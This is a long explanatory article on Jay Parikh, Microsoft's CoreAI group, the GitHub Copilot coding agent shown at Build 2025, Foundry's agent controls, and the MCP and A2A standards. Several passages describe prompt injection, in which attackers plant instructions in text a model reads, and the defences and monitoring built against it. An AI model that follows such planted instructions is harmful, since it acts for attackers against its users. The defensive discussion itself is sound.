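# Jay Parikh at Microsoft Build 2025: coding agents and the open agentic web

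## Jay Parikh and Microsoft's CoreAI group before Build 2025

Jay Parikh is an engineering executive who has headed CoreAI, the Microsoft group for AI platforms and developer tools, since January 2025. He spoke at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers, held in Seattle from 19 to 22 May 2025. Much of the conference concerned AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model plans steps and uses tools to carry out a task. Parikh presented the platform on which Microsoft wanted developers to build agents. He also helped demonstrate one of Microsoft's own agents, which takes a written programming task and submits code for a person to review.

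Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a shared store that records every past change. Someone who wants to change the code usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect, comment on, and accept or reject. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts repositories and the discussions around them. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement, so that products from different makers work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic started, is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

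### From Facebook to Microsoft

Parikh held leadership posts at the content delivery company Akamai and the social networking company Ning before he joined Facebook in 2009. There he led the teams that built and ran the data centres, servers and software that the site ran on. Facebook grew from 300 million users to more than 3 billion in those years, according to the biography attached to Parikh's *GitHub Universe 2026* (2026). His other projects included subsea cables and Aquila, an unsuccessful drone for beaming internet access to rural areas, according to NDTV's *Microsoft Hires Meta's Former Engineering Head Jay Parikh* (2024).

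Parikh left Facebook in early 2021, by his own account in Techstrong TV's *From Facebook to Lacework* (2021). CRN's *Lacework Snags Facebook Engineer Lead Jay Parikh As Co-CEO* puts his departure in February 2021. Reuters' *Facebook VP of engineering Jay Parikh says leaving company* (2020) dates his announcement to 28 January 2020, but he planned to stay for a transition of some months.

Parikh became an adviser to Lacework, a cloud security start-up, in May 2021. The company named him co-chief executive that July (Lacework, 2021), and he later became chief executive. Fortinet, a security vendor, bought Lacework in 2024 (CRN, *Fortinet Completes Acquisition Of Former Cloud Security Unicorn Lacework*).

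Parikh's move to Microsoft began when he ran into Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, at a conference in the summer of 2024. The two had known each other for about 15 years. Nadella phoned him soon afterwards. Parikh told Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is racing to build an AI ‘agent factory’*, an interview for The Verge, that they talked about the future of AI until Nadella suggested that he come and help "transform the company".

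Nadella (2024), in *Microsoft names Jay Parikh as a member of the senior leadership team*, announced the hire on 31 October without specifying the job, and said Parikh would first spend some months learning about the company. The wire story that NDTV carried reported the hire alongside Microsoft's trouble bringing data centres online fast enough, a natural connection given his work at Facebook. On 13 January 2025, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Says Recent Hire Parikh Will Oversee New AI Engineering Group* (2025) reported that he would instead run a new division, and noted that Microsoft had not previously disclosed his role. In Runtime's *Microsoft's Jay Parikh*, Parikh said he joined at the end of October 2024, spent a couple of months meeting people, and took on CoreAI in January.

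### What CoreAI was for

The new division's full name was CoreAI – Platform and Tools. In the memo that created it, *Introducing CoreAI*, Nadella (2025) argued that AI was changing every layer of the "app stack", the layers of software that an application needs to run. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would supply the underlying computing. Developers would build on top of it with GitHub, the code editor VS Code, and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for building and running AI applications and agents. CoreAI's job was to turn these into one system for both Microsoft's own product teams and outside customers.

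Nadella assembled the group from existing teams. He moved in the Developer Division, which makes Microsoft's programming tools, and the AI Platform team. The office of Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, contributed its teams for AI supercomputers and for the software that runs agents, along with Engineering Thrive, an internal programme on developer productivity. The Stack listed four established leaders who now reported to Parikh: Julia Liuson, president of the Developer Division; Eric Boyd of AI Platform; Tim Bozarth of developer infrastructure; and Jason Taylor, a deputy chief technology officer.

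Nadella's memo also made CoreAI responsible for building out GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. He wanted a "tight feedback loop" in which the people building Copilot, itself a large AI product, would find out early what the underlying platform lacked.

Parikh ran only part of Microsoft's AI work, although Axios' *Microsoft's need for AI speed* (2025) described his team as responsible for AI "across the company". Scott Guthrie kept the cloud business, Mustafa Suleyman led a separate consumer AI effort, and the product teams had their own AI plans. Much of what Parikh wanted therefore depended on people who did not work for him. He told Axios that he had spent most of his time since arriving talking to people to learn how the company worked, and called it "confusing, but it's awesome".

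In February 2025, Parikh and Scott held a town hall at Microsoft's Silicon Valley campus. Parikh said that combining infrastructure, platform and tools in one group made its mission simple. Microsoft's *Accelerating the AI Platform Shift* quotes that mission as "to empower every developer to shape the future with AI". Most of his other advice was about organisation. He wanted fewer layers and silos because "complexity is the enemy of scale".

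At a company meeting in March, Parikh explained how Microsoft would make money from developers, The Information reported. He argued that AI models were becoming commodities because cheaper ones from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from Microsoft's own researchers performed nearly as well as OpenAI's. Cheap models would make it easier for other companies to build AI applications, and Microsoft could sell them the tools to do it.

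### The agent factory

Parikh called this plan the "agent factory". He explained it to Warren before his Build keynote ended, in an interview that The Verge published on 22 May 2025. Later that year he explained it at greater length to Soma Somasegar, a Microsoft veteran who had become an investor at the venture firm Madrona.

In the later account, Madrona's *Microsoft's Agent Factory*, Parikh recalls sketching the factory for his team in ASCII art. AI models and technology from Microsoft's research arm arrive at a loading dock, and a production line assembles them into "some AI capability". For now that usually means an agent, and his examples were agents for writing code, reviewing code, biology and fraud. He first had in mind how Microsoft should make products, then decided that nearly every company not founded today would have to create something similar. With Warren he stressed this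 broader version, in which any organisation can turn Microsoft's platform into its own agent factory.

When Parikh described his factory idea to Bill Gates at their first one-on-one meeting, Gates interrupted to say that he had thought of Microsoft in 1975 as a "software factory". Parikh says he hadn't known this. Gates's factory was Microsoft itself, a company full of programmers producing software, whereas in the version Parikh gave Warren, the customers own the factories and Microsoft sells them the machinery.

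Parikh told Somasegar that for decades developers had interviewed their customers, designed a schema (the layout of a database), written business logic (the rules for what the program does with the data) and put a user interface around the result. For a shop's refund page, for example, a programmer decides in advance that purchases less than 30 days old qualify, and the program applies that rule the same way every time. In the kind of software Parikh has in mind, the developer would instead give a model the refund policy and some tools, perhaps one for looking up orders and one for issuing payments, and the model would work out which tools to use and in what order. The model may handle a request that no programmer foresaw, but it may also get a routine one wrong, and Parikh conceded that models do some things "slower and worse".

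That is why he told Warren that developers should start with the model instead of "duct-taping a little AI to an existing app". He said they should then add what he calls scaffolding, the software that connects the model to tools and data and keeps it secure.

Nadella had made much the same argument a month before he founded CoreAI. On the BG2 podcast in December 2024, he said that business applications are essentially databases with business logic attached, and that this logic "is all going to these agents". The Stack contrasted his prediction with a paper by Ryen White of Microsoft Research and Chirag Shah of the University of Washington, who had found that interaction between agents remained a serious problem and often produced inefficiency and conflict. One remedy they proposed was to store an agent's workflow and rerun it later with fewer calls to the model. That means keeping the same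 steps once an agent has found some that work, so the two kinds of software may end up more alike than Parikh's contrast suggests.

The agent factory idea makes a fairly definite business forecast that companies will want many agents of their own and a choice of models, and that the supplier of everything around the model will do well. Microsoft already offered a choice of models. Parikh told Somasegar that GitHub Copilot offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as well as Microsoft's own, and that Foundry had thousands. It was unclear whether Microsoft would be the supplier that did well. Warren pointed out that OpenAI, Microsoft's main partner in AI, was building a platform that could easily compete with Microsoft.

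Parikh was much vaguer about how a company would know that it had built such a factory, or that it was worth having. He told Somasegar that firms that work it out will "look entirely different" within two years, while the rest will be pleased with a 15% productivity gain as their competitors pull away. He offered no test for telling which group a firm was in. He admitted to Warren that "there was no ROI" (return on investment) in the chatbot years, but he expected better from agents because customers had moved on and the models had improved a great deal.

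Parikh found the share of a company's code that AI writes "largely uninteresting", since engineers could still be toiling away at bug reports and old code whatever the percentage. He preferred to track how much of their time was free for focused, creative work, which Engineering Thrive does inside Microsoft. That seems the better measure, though he gave Somasegar no results from it.

Parikh was openly dissatisfied with how AI products are checked. Evaluations, the tests that developers run before release, can give good scores to a product that customers then hate. He also thought nothing in AI would work in large companies without observability, by which he meant being able to monitor, trace and audit what a system has done. He described that work as "super early" and expected start-ups to do much of it.

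### GitHub Copilot before Build

GitHub Copilot was the Microsoft product closest to Parikh's description. GitHub introduced it in 2021 as an "AI pair programmer". Its main feature was code completion, which suggested what came next as a developer typed. GitHub later added a chat window and then a feature for editing several files at once.

In February 2025, GitHub added agent mode to Copilot in a preview version of VS Code. Copilot could now write code, check the result of running it, fix the errors and repeat until the task was complete, including steps the user had not specified. GitHub explained at the time that Copilot could suggest terminal commands but asked the developer to execute them. Agent mode still ran in the editor, with the developer present.

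In the same announcement, Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, previewed Project Padawan, a coding agent that would work without the developer's attention. It was code-named after the apprentices in *Star Wars*. A developer would assign Copilot an issue, GitHub's term for a written task or bug report, and Copilot would work on it in the cloud and return a tested pull request. Dohmke promised it for later that year, and it launched as the GitHub Copilot coding agent on 19 May, the first day of Build. His launch post for GitHub refers back to Padawan, and The Letter Two's *The New GitHub Copilot Agent Doesn’t Just Help You Code* (2025) explicitly identifies the coding agent as Project Padawan.

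Dohmke showed Padawan less than four weeks after Nadella founded CoreAI, so work on Padawan had almost certainly begun before Parikh had any responsibility for Copilot. By May, though, Parikh was describing its approach as the direction of the whole field. He told Axios that coding tools were shifting from completing a programmer's code to taking on entire tasks, and he promised demonstrations at Build.

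### The timetable of the conference

Microsoft held an event for press and creators in Seattle on Sunday 18 May, the day before the conference opened. Scott gave a presentation and Parikh took questions. Parikh again talked about speed, telling reporters that perhaps a quarter or a third of the problem of getting Microsoft to move faster was cultural and the rest was tools and infrastructure.

Nadella and Scott gave the opening keynote on Monday 19 May. Microsoft's *A Developer’s Guide to Build 2025* (2025) lists a two-hour keynote at 9 a.m. the next day with Parikh, Guthrie and Charles Lamanna, who ran Microsoft's Copilot products for business and industry. They were to cover the first day's news in more depth for developers. Photo captions from Microsoft (2025) confirm that all three spoke that day.

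## Parikh's keynote and the GitHub Copilot coding agent, 20 May 2025

Microsoft called the Tuesday session the "unpack the tech" keynote. Its cloud blog later highlighted Parikh's remark there that "as builders, our most precious resource is time".

The fullest list of his aims comes from Janea Systems' *12 Highlights from Microsoft Build 2025 Keynote* (2025), a blog post by a software contractor that works with Microsoft. The post is careless. It puts Nadella's keynote on the wrong day and expands MCP as "Model Configuration Profiles", but its account of Parikh's aims is believable because it fits what he told reporters that week. He wanted to rebuild the whole software development process around AI, using tools that AI drives instead of older tools with some AI assistance added. He also wanted developers to have openness and choice. The first aim is his complaint about duct-taping AI to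 existing apps, applied to programmers' own tools.

Besides writing code, software development involves planning, testing, releasing and maintaining software, and eventually moving it to newer technology. According to Janea Systems, the keynote included a demonstration in which Copilot planned and carried out the move of an old Java application to a current Azure service, then summarised its changes for review. Another showed the Azure SRE Agent, which monitors running software (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). Janea describes this agent detecting a fault, undoing the change that caused it and writing the report afterwards "without human intervention". Microsoft was slightly more guarded, writing that the agent responds to incidents and troubleshoots autonomously.

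"Choice" mostly meant choice of AI model. Microsoft had just added Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to its catalogue. On openness, GitHub (2025) promised that the following month it would start releasing the code of Copilot Chat, its chat extension for VS Code, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

In *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025), James Governor of the analyst firm RedMonk liked the release of the code, which he thought would help VS Code compete with newer editors such as Cursor and Windsurf. He was much less impressed by the choice of models. He noted that nearly all the developer tools Microsoft showed ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, while Google could lead its own events with its own model, Gemini. He thought Microsoft was offering choice partly because it had no leading model of its own. That seems right, though the policy still benefits customers who want to switch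 models.

### How the coding agent works

A developer starts by assigning an issue to Copilot on GitHub's website, in its mobile app or from the command line, as they would assign it to a colleague. They can also use chat to ask for a pull request. The agent adds an eyes emoji to the issue to show the team that it has started. It then boots a virtual machine, a temporary software-based computer in a data centre, and copies the repository onto it.

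Next the agent has to find the code behind the form. It uses GitHub's code search to fetch the relevant code and passes it to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model also receives the issue's discussion and any attached screenshots. If the team has connected outside tools through MCP, the agent can fetch material from those too.

The agent also receives the team's written instructions from a file in the repository named copilot-instructions.md, where a team might record its naming conventions or preferred testing library. The file matters because the agent doesn't learn from one job to the next. Gergely Orosz admits in *Microsoft is dogfooding AI dev tools’ future*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, that he keeps forgetting this about coding agents. He'll show one how to query a database table, and afterwards it retains nothing he told it.

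The agent then edits the code and runs the project's tests and linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes and untidy style. It saves each set of changes as a commit on a branch, which keeps them separate from the main version. As it works, it adds the commits to a draft pull request and updates the description. A session log shows the model's reasoning and the checks it ran.

When the agent finishes, it tags the developer for review. The developer might comment that the form should also tell people what they typed wrong. The agent then proposes further changes in response.

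The coding agent runs on GitHub Actions, the service that many projects already used to test and release code automatically. Agent mode in VS Code generally ran on the developer's computer, so an agent meant to work unattended needed a machine somewhere else. Dohmke wrote in GitHub's launch post that Actions had been the only candidate since Project Padawan began. Actions was already running more than 40 million jobs each weekday.

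Governor thought the pull request suited agents better than the editor did. An agent may take a long time over a task, and a developer who waits for it in an editor loses concentration. Pull requests have always let people pick up each other's work hours or days later. Other companies had come to a similar view. OpenAI had introduced Codex, a coding agent that also works in the background, days earlier. Google launched its own agent, Jules, the same week and promoted its GitHub integration.

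### Limits and approvals at launch

The coding agent launched as a public preview, which meant GitHub could still change it. GitHub's own teams and selected customers had tried it privately first. GitHub reported that they found it did best on tasks of low to medium complexity in well-tested code, such as fixing bugs, adding features, extending tests, improving documentation and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Alongside this finding, GitHub published praise from the car retailer Carvana and the consultancy EY, but no success rate. The condition about tests matters because plenty of company software has few of them, which leaves the agent with much less to check its work against.

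At first, only subscribers to two of the more expensive plans, Copilot Pro+ and Copilot Enterprise, could use the agent. It had to be turned on for each repository, and in an Enterprise account an administrator also had to allow it. In late June, GitHub (2025) opened it to the cheaper Copilot Pro plan, and soon afterwards to students and teachers.

The agent also drew on two allowances, one for time on GitHub Actions and one for "premium requests" to AI models. GitHub (2025) explained that from 4 June, every request the agent made to a model would count as one premium request. A single task can need many requests, so a developer couldn't easily tell beforehand how many an issue would use.

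GitHub's *About assigning tasks to Copilot*, the documentation from those first weeks, lists many other restrictions. The agent could work in only one repository at a time and opened exactly one pull request per task. It always started from the repository's default branch, so it couldn't build on unfinished work on another branch. It also couldn't work on a pull request that a person had opened. GitHub (2025) eased that last restriction in October by letting developers call Copilot into their own pull requests. The agent still put its changes in a second pull request on top of the first, and the original stayed unchanged until its owner accepted them.

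According to the list, the coding agent did not apply Copilot's content exclusion setting, which is meant to make Copilot ignore particular files. The agent could read and change those files, which should have worried administrators.

GitHub built most of its safeguards around the agent's power to change code. Only people with write permission for a repository could assign work to the agent, and GitHub hid everyone else's comments from it. The agent could push changes only to branches whose names began with "copilot/", so it could not push to the main branch. GitHub limited the agent's internet access to a list of trusted destinations, which customers could edit. It also removed hidden text from issues before passing them to the model, to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read and may follow.

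People had to approve the agent's work at two points. First, someone with write access had to look at the new code and click a button before the project's own Actions workflows would run on it. These workflows are automatic jobs that build, test and sometimes release the software. The agent could still run tests inside its temporary machine without approval.

The second point was the merge, when the changes enter the main code. The agent could not merge its own work, so a person had to be involved. The developer who had requested the work could not approve it. As Dohmke's post explains, this restriction exists so that the agent's work cannot bypass a repository's "required reviews" rule. TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps* described the default guardrails as strict, but they guaranteed review by a second person only if the team had set that rule. Otherwise, the developer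 who assigned the issue could merge the result alone.

Governor thought human approval was essential because somebody has to take responsibility for the code. Dohmke made a similar case to businesses in the press release, where he called work with agents on GitHub "configurable, steerable, and verifiable".

### The live demonstration

Parikh demonstrated the agent with Jessica Hawk, a Microsoft vice-president for data, AI and digital applications. They played a development team with Copilot as its third member, and their imaginary project was a web page listing conference events. Orosz, who had paid his own way to Seattle, described the demonstration in some detail.

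Parikh played a new team member who didn't know the code, and began by asking Copilot to explain it. Orosz called this a basic but useful way to use AI. Parikh then asked the agent to improve the project's Readme, the file that introduces a repository to newcomers, and it opened a pull request. Orosz noticed that GitHub labelled the agent as working on behalf of a named developer. He approved, because many start-ups were selling agents as independent workers and leaving human programmers to clean up the mistakes.

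The presenters also showed how to assign the agent an issue and how it followed the team's instruction file. Through MCP, it could open a design in Figma, a program for designing web pages, and turn it into working code. Copilot drafted commit messages, and Orosz thought it did this well enough to save a lot of effort.

In the last exchange, a code reviewer commented on the agent's pull request, asking for a diagram of how the code fitted together, drawn with the Mermaid.js library. The agent started immediately and added the diagram to the pull request. Orosz did not find this technically surprising, since a comment is just more text input for the model, but he thought Microsoft had integrated it well into the way programmers already work.

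After watching the agent fetch the Figma files, DeeDee Walsh (2025) concluded in *What we learned at Microsoft Build*, a post for a company that sells software migration, that "the capabilities seem endless here". Orosz accepted that the demonstration was real but found it underwhelming from a company of Microsoft's size. Microsoft had stressed that everything on stage was live and used tools that developers could try immediately, which he took as a dig at Apple for faking a demonstration of its own AI. However, only people on the two eligible plans could try the coding agent immediately.

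One of Orosz's reasons was that the project was a website, the kind of software that language models handle best. The code was also simple, every ticket was very clearly written, and the presenters had rehearsed well. Working programmers deal with large, messy code and many colleagues, which the demonstration lacked. Orosz judged the output "okay" and said that tools such as Lovable or bolt.new could produce the same thing from a single prompt. He acknowledged that none of it would have been possible a year earlier.

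These criticisms are fair, and they are close to GitHub's own description of the agent. A small, tidy events page with well-defined tickets is roughly what GitHub meant by "low to medium complexity". The demonstration was better evidence of how well Microsoft had integrated its tools. Orosz praised this, saying he had not seen any other company show AI tools working across so much of the job, from planning to fixing faults in running software. The demonstration did not show whether the agent could handle difficult code, which Microsoft's own .NET programmers were already testing in public.

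### Azure AI Foundry and its controls on agents

Parikh also presented Azure AI Foundry, which Walsh noted Microsoft was now calling the "Agent Factory". She listed a catalogue of starter agents, a way to connect agents to a company's data, and a router that picks a suitable model for each prompt. The Foundry Agent Service, which runs the finished agents, had just become generally available, while the coding agent was still in preview.

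A Palestinian tech worker interrupted this part of Parikh's keynote to protest against Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli government, and Parikh stood silent before resuming, as Warren reported in *Palestinian developer disrupts Microsoft keynote*. Microsoft had said the week before that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but PC Gamer's *Microsoft's Build conference interrupted by renewed protests* (2025) quotes the company's admission that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

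Foundry's controls cover testing, monitoring and identity. For testing, Janea Systems mentions "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find out how it fails. As an example of ordinary evaluation, it cites the brewer Heineken, which used Foundry to check that its chatbot behaved in line with the company's values. Developers could also compare a new model with the old one on live work and switch back if the new one did worse. Governor singled this out as good practice because it limits the damage a bad model can do.

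Foundry Observability, then in preview, monitored agents by recording their reasoning steps and each tool call. If a shop's refund agent paid a customer who didn't qualify, the record could show whether the agent had looked up the wrong order or misapplied the policy to the right one.

Entra Agent ID, a new feature of Microsoft's Entra system for managing sign-ins and access, could give every agent built in Foundry its own identity. When an agent uses an employee's account, its recorded activity looks like the employee's. A separate identity lets administrators tell the two apart and withdraw the agent's access without locking out the employee. Foundry also had filters for harmful content and prompt injection, and links to Defender, Microsoft's security monitoring product.

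GitHub decided for its customers that some of the coding agent's steps would wait for a person. Observability and Agent ID help a company find out what its agent did and restrict what it can reach, but neither makes the refund agent stop and ask before it pays. The company building the agent has to decide when it should stop and ask.

Axios and Warren both interviewed Parikh around the conference, and neither quotes him on safety or human oversight. He talked to both about learning faster than competitors, and told Axios that an agent given a task "can just go off and build stuff, fix stuff, secure stuff". Janea Systems and Walsh list Foundry's security features but attribute no argument about them to him.

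Orosz found every Microsoft presenter equally upbeat. None mentioned that models make things up or get stuck, though he was sure they knew. He guessed that Microsoft saw little risk in being too optimistic about AI and a large risk in being too cautious, because it had watched Google invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only for OpenAI to use it to build ChatGPT. Later that year, Parikh spoke more frankly to Somasegar about how immature the monitoring of AI systems was.

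## The open agentic web and its standards, from Build 2025 to 2026

Companies that build agents on Foundry will usually want them to work with software that Microsoft doesn't make. Microsoft's answer at Build was the "open agentic web", which its 19 May announcement post described as an internet on which "AI agents make decisions and perform tasks on behalf of users or organizations". "Open" referred to shared standards, above all MCP.

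### The browser wars and the aggregators

Kevin Scott made the fullest case for openness at the press event on 18 May, saying that agents would reach their potential only if they could "talk to everything in the world" (GeekWire, 2025). He argued that the early browser makers would have created a "less interesting version of the web" if they had tied it to their own protocols. Microsoft was one of those browser makers, and in the 1990s critics accused it of trying to control the web through Internet Explorer, which it had built into Windows. Its current browser, Edge, runs on Google's open-source engine.

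Scott said it didn't matter whether Microsoft's opinion prevailed, as long as the industry quickly settled on something everyone would use. He liked MCP because it was simple and developers could add to it later. He compared it to HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request web pages. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, he told reporters and analysts that "your imagination" would shape the agentic web, "not just a handful of companies".

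Scott was more direct about Microsoft's interest when he spoke to Dan Shipper, host of a podcast for the media company Every. Microsoft makes agents, and they are more useful if they can reach other companies' systems. He also wanted every system inside Microsoft to use one protocol, because otherwise customers would get agents whose abilities depended on how the company was organised.

In his keynote, Nadella focused more on who would profit. According to excerpts that CRN published, he said the past 10 or 15 years had been about "aggregator power", and he expected a big shift. Aggregators, such as search engines and social networks, stand between websites and their readers. Nadella thought any developer would soon be able to combine information from many sites without going through an aggregator. He also looked forward to every business application being available as an MCP server, so that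 an agent could complete a job using several of them.

The history of the web supports Scott's claim about innovation better than Nadella's claim about power. HTTP stayed open, and Google still came to dominate search and browsers. An open protocol lets a newcomer connect to everyone else but doesn't bring the newcomer any users. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to prefer open protocols, because it lacked a leading model.

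### Parikh on openness

Much less of Parikh's thinking about standards is in print. He took questions at the same press event, and Microsoft's press page lists a video called "The Agentic Web: A conversation with Jay Parikh [Part 2]" but gives only its title. Warren's article on the agent factory mentions MCP, but the remark is Warren's own.

In interviews later in 2025, Parikh discussed choice of models. He said in Madrona's *From Software Factory to Agent Factory* that "being dogmatic about having only one choice or one model" is not what people want. In Analyse Asia's *Raise Your Level of AI Ambition*, he advised start-ups to split a product into parts and pick a model for each. A hard part might need a large closed model, while a cheaper open-source one could handle the rest.

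This is a narrower kind of openness than Scott's. A customer could try many models within Foundry without making its agents any better at working with other companies' agents. Parikh's career suggests he has some sympathy for the broader kind. The biography on his GitHub post mentions leadership roles in the Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data centre hardware.

### How MCP works

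Parikh's demonstration used MCP to fetch a web page design from Figma. In a simplified example of a similar request, the maker of a design program runs an MCP server, which is software that accepts requests in the standard format. The developer's editor contains an MCP client, which requests a list of the server's functions. The server returns the name of each function, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. One function might fetch the layout of a page, and another might export an image.

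The client passes this list to the model. If the developer has asked for a working sign-up page, the model will probably request the layout, giving the function's name and the page's identifier. The client sends the request to the server, which runs the function and returns the layout. The client then passes the layout to the model, which can start on the code or request another function.

The model reads the descriptions as it works, so nobody has to program in advance which function it should use. Without tools, a model can only suggest steps, and "you become its hands", as Rafael Granados puts it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*.

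The main reason to make this a standard is that developers would have less software to write. Suppose a company has 10 agents and 20 tools. If every agent needs every tool and each pair needs its own connector, developers must write 10 × 20 = 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, each agent needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of 10 + 20 = 30 implementations. With two agents and two tools, both methods need four pieces of software, but the difference grows quickly as more agents and tools are added.

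Two hundred is an upper limit, because few companies want every agent to use every tool. MCP removes the repeated programming, but someone still has to decide what each agent may do with each tool.

### What A2A and NLWeb add

An MCP server usually offers defined functions. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets an agent hand a task to another agent, which works out its own steps. The shop's refund agent, for example, could look up an order through MCP. If the parcel had gone missing, the agent could use A2A to hand the investigation to the courier's agent, without knowing which systems the courier uses.

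To do that, it first needs a description of what the courier's agent can do. An A2A agent publishes this description in an Agent Card, an idea that Salesforce contributed. Surapaneni, a Google executive, told The Information that MCP "works great" for a single developer or department with full access to its data and tools. He saw A2A as the way to cross the boundaries between departments and companies.

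At Build, Microsoft introduced NLWeb, an open-source project that lets visitors query a website in ordinary language. The owner of a recipe site, for example, can connect NLWeb to the site's data and a model of their choice. Visitors can then ask for a vegetarian dinner that takes half an hour, instead of searching by keyword. Every NLWeb site is also an MCP server, so agents can make the same request. Scott told Shipper that NLWeb would do for agents what HTML does for browsers.

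The benefit to the recipe site is less clear. If it depends on advertising, an agent that takes the recipe and leaves brings it no income. Nilay Patel of The Verge raised this with Scott in *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on how AI can save the web*, asking why anyone would want agents to use their services this way and how they would make money. Scott had told Shipper that everyone's incentives would have to align. NLWeb supplies the technical connection, but the site's owner still has to find a way to charge for it.

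### Microsoft's commitments and the security worries

At Build, Microsoft promised MCP support in GitHub, Copilot Studio, Dynamics 365, Foundry, its Semantic Kernel toolkit and Windows 11. Foundry's agent service would also support A2A. VentureBeat was too optimistic in concluding that agent products from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would be compatible from their first releases, because two companies can implement the same specification differently.

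Microsoft and GitHub also joined MCP's steering committee and announced two contributions to the protocol. One was an updated authorization specification, which lets people use their existing sign-in methods to give an agent access to something like a storage drive. The other was a design for a registry, a central list of MCP servers that any organisation could run publicly or for its own staff.

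The registry is meant to keep agents from connecting to malicious or badly made servers. A company can list the servers it has checked and restrict its agents to them. Microsoft also planned a Windows registry of servers it had vetted itself.

Authorization concerns what an agent may access after it connects. The new specification gave users a safer way to grant that access. Scott also wanted an agent to work out which systems a task required, then ask both the user and the systems' administrators for permission before starting. He thought this would be "relatively straightforward" to build on MCP, though not easy.

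Shipper raised the harder problem that MCP had no equivalent of the same-origin policy in browsers, which broadly stops code from one website from reading another site's data. An agent connected to a company's email and to an unfamiliar server may handle text from both in one task, so a prompt injection in one might affect what the agent does with the other. A registry can't fully prevent this, because a legitimate server may return text that an attacker wrote.

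Scott admitted that he didn't know exactly what the right security model was. He expected the community to agree on one fairly easily because the protocol was so simple. Simplicity makes a protocol easier to change, but it doesn't solve the problem of how a model should distinguish information from instructions. Scott also rejected Shipper's suggestion that an open system must be harder to secure than a closed one, and imagined personal agents that would watch for suspicious activity on their owners' accounts.

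### How open is it?

Anyone can implement MCP or A2A, or run NLWeb, without buying anything from Microsoft, but much of what surrounds them in Microsoft's platform is the company's own technology. Parikh told Analyse Asia that a newly deployed agent automatically gets an Entra identity. Its requests for data first go through Purview, Microsoft's product for controlling how data is used.

Suppose the shop moves its refund agent from Foundry to Google's cloud. The MCP server for its order database should need little change, because Google's agents can use the same protocol. But the shop would have to keep paying Microsoft for the agent's Entra identity, access rules, Purview policies and monitoring set-up, or recreate them elsewhere. The standards therefore make it easier to switch the model or the tools, but help much less with leaving the platform.

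Build 2026 again combined openness with reliance on Microsoft products. Microsoft (2026) invited developers to keep the frameworks they already used, but also to "build in GitHub, run in Foundry" and publish to Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft gave Foundry IQ, its service for company knowledge bases, an MCP server that any compatible application can use. Forrester's *Microsoft Build 2026* welcomed Rayfin, a tool for setting up the parts of an application that users don't see, and noted that it requires Microsoft Fabric, the company's data platform.

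Microsoft is open about all this, and it fits the agent factory plan, in which the company earns its money from the machinery. But it makes one claim in Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026) hard to accept. Tim Frank, a Microsoft vice-president for AI monetisation, said that "we do not have conflicting interests about operating as a platform", yet Microsoft sells its own agents, which compete with others that run on its platform.

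AlgeriaTech News advised companies to buy only agent products that support MCP and A2A, calling the neutral governance of these protocols the clearest available protection against lock-in. The advice is sensible, but the protection covers only connections, so companies could still be locked in through identity, data and monitoring.

### Who governs the standards now

MCP was already winning when Microsoft adopted it. Sam Altman had announced in March 2025 that OpenAI would support MCP across its products. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* treats this as close to decisive, because OpenAI was adopting its most direct competitor's standard.

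On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others.

Eight companies, including Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for the top level of membership in the Agentic AI Foundation. The Stack reported that this gave them influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and approval of new projects. Another 97 members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase, joined in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Shared membership is much more neutral than ownership by one AI company, though the members that pay the most have more influence.

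Google gave A2A, which Scott had shown on the same slide as MCP, to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 to keep it "vendor-agnostic", in Google's words. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that on 17 August 2026 the protocol moved into the same foundation as MCP.

Microsoft also contributes to MCP's technical work through its engineer Caitie McCaffrey, one of the protocol's core maintainers. In July 2026, the maintainers released the largest revision since the protocol's launch. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that Anthropic first built MCP to connect one application to a program on the same computer. The connection stayed open, and the server could keep a record of earlier exchanges. This became awkward for large online services, which spread their traffic over many machines and had to send each user back to the machine that held their session.

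The new version of MCP is stateless, so each request carries everything needed to process it and any available machine can answer. The revision also guarantees developers at least twelve months between the decision to retire a feature and its removal. For slow jobs, an official extension lets the server return an identifier that the client can use to collect the result later. This brings MCP somewhat closer to A2A, which is partly meant for handing over long tasks.

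*MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) also describes stricter authorization. Clients must now check which sign-in service issued a response. This blocks attacks that rely on confusing one service with another. A company can also use its own sign-in system to control which MCP servers its employees may use. These changes continue the work Microsoft promised at Build, but they don't settle Shipper's question about mixing trusted and untrusted material. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* still lists weak credentials, software vulnerabilities and inconsistent implementations as practical risks.

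### How much people use them

When MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, it had 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits that developers use to build with it, according to Soria Parra (2025) in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*. Monthly downloads of the kit for the TypeScript programming language rose from 35 million in November 2025 to 295.6 million in October 2026, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Combined downloads of the TypeScript and Python kits passed 650 million in the 30 days to mid-November.

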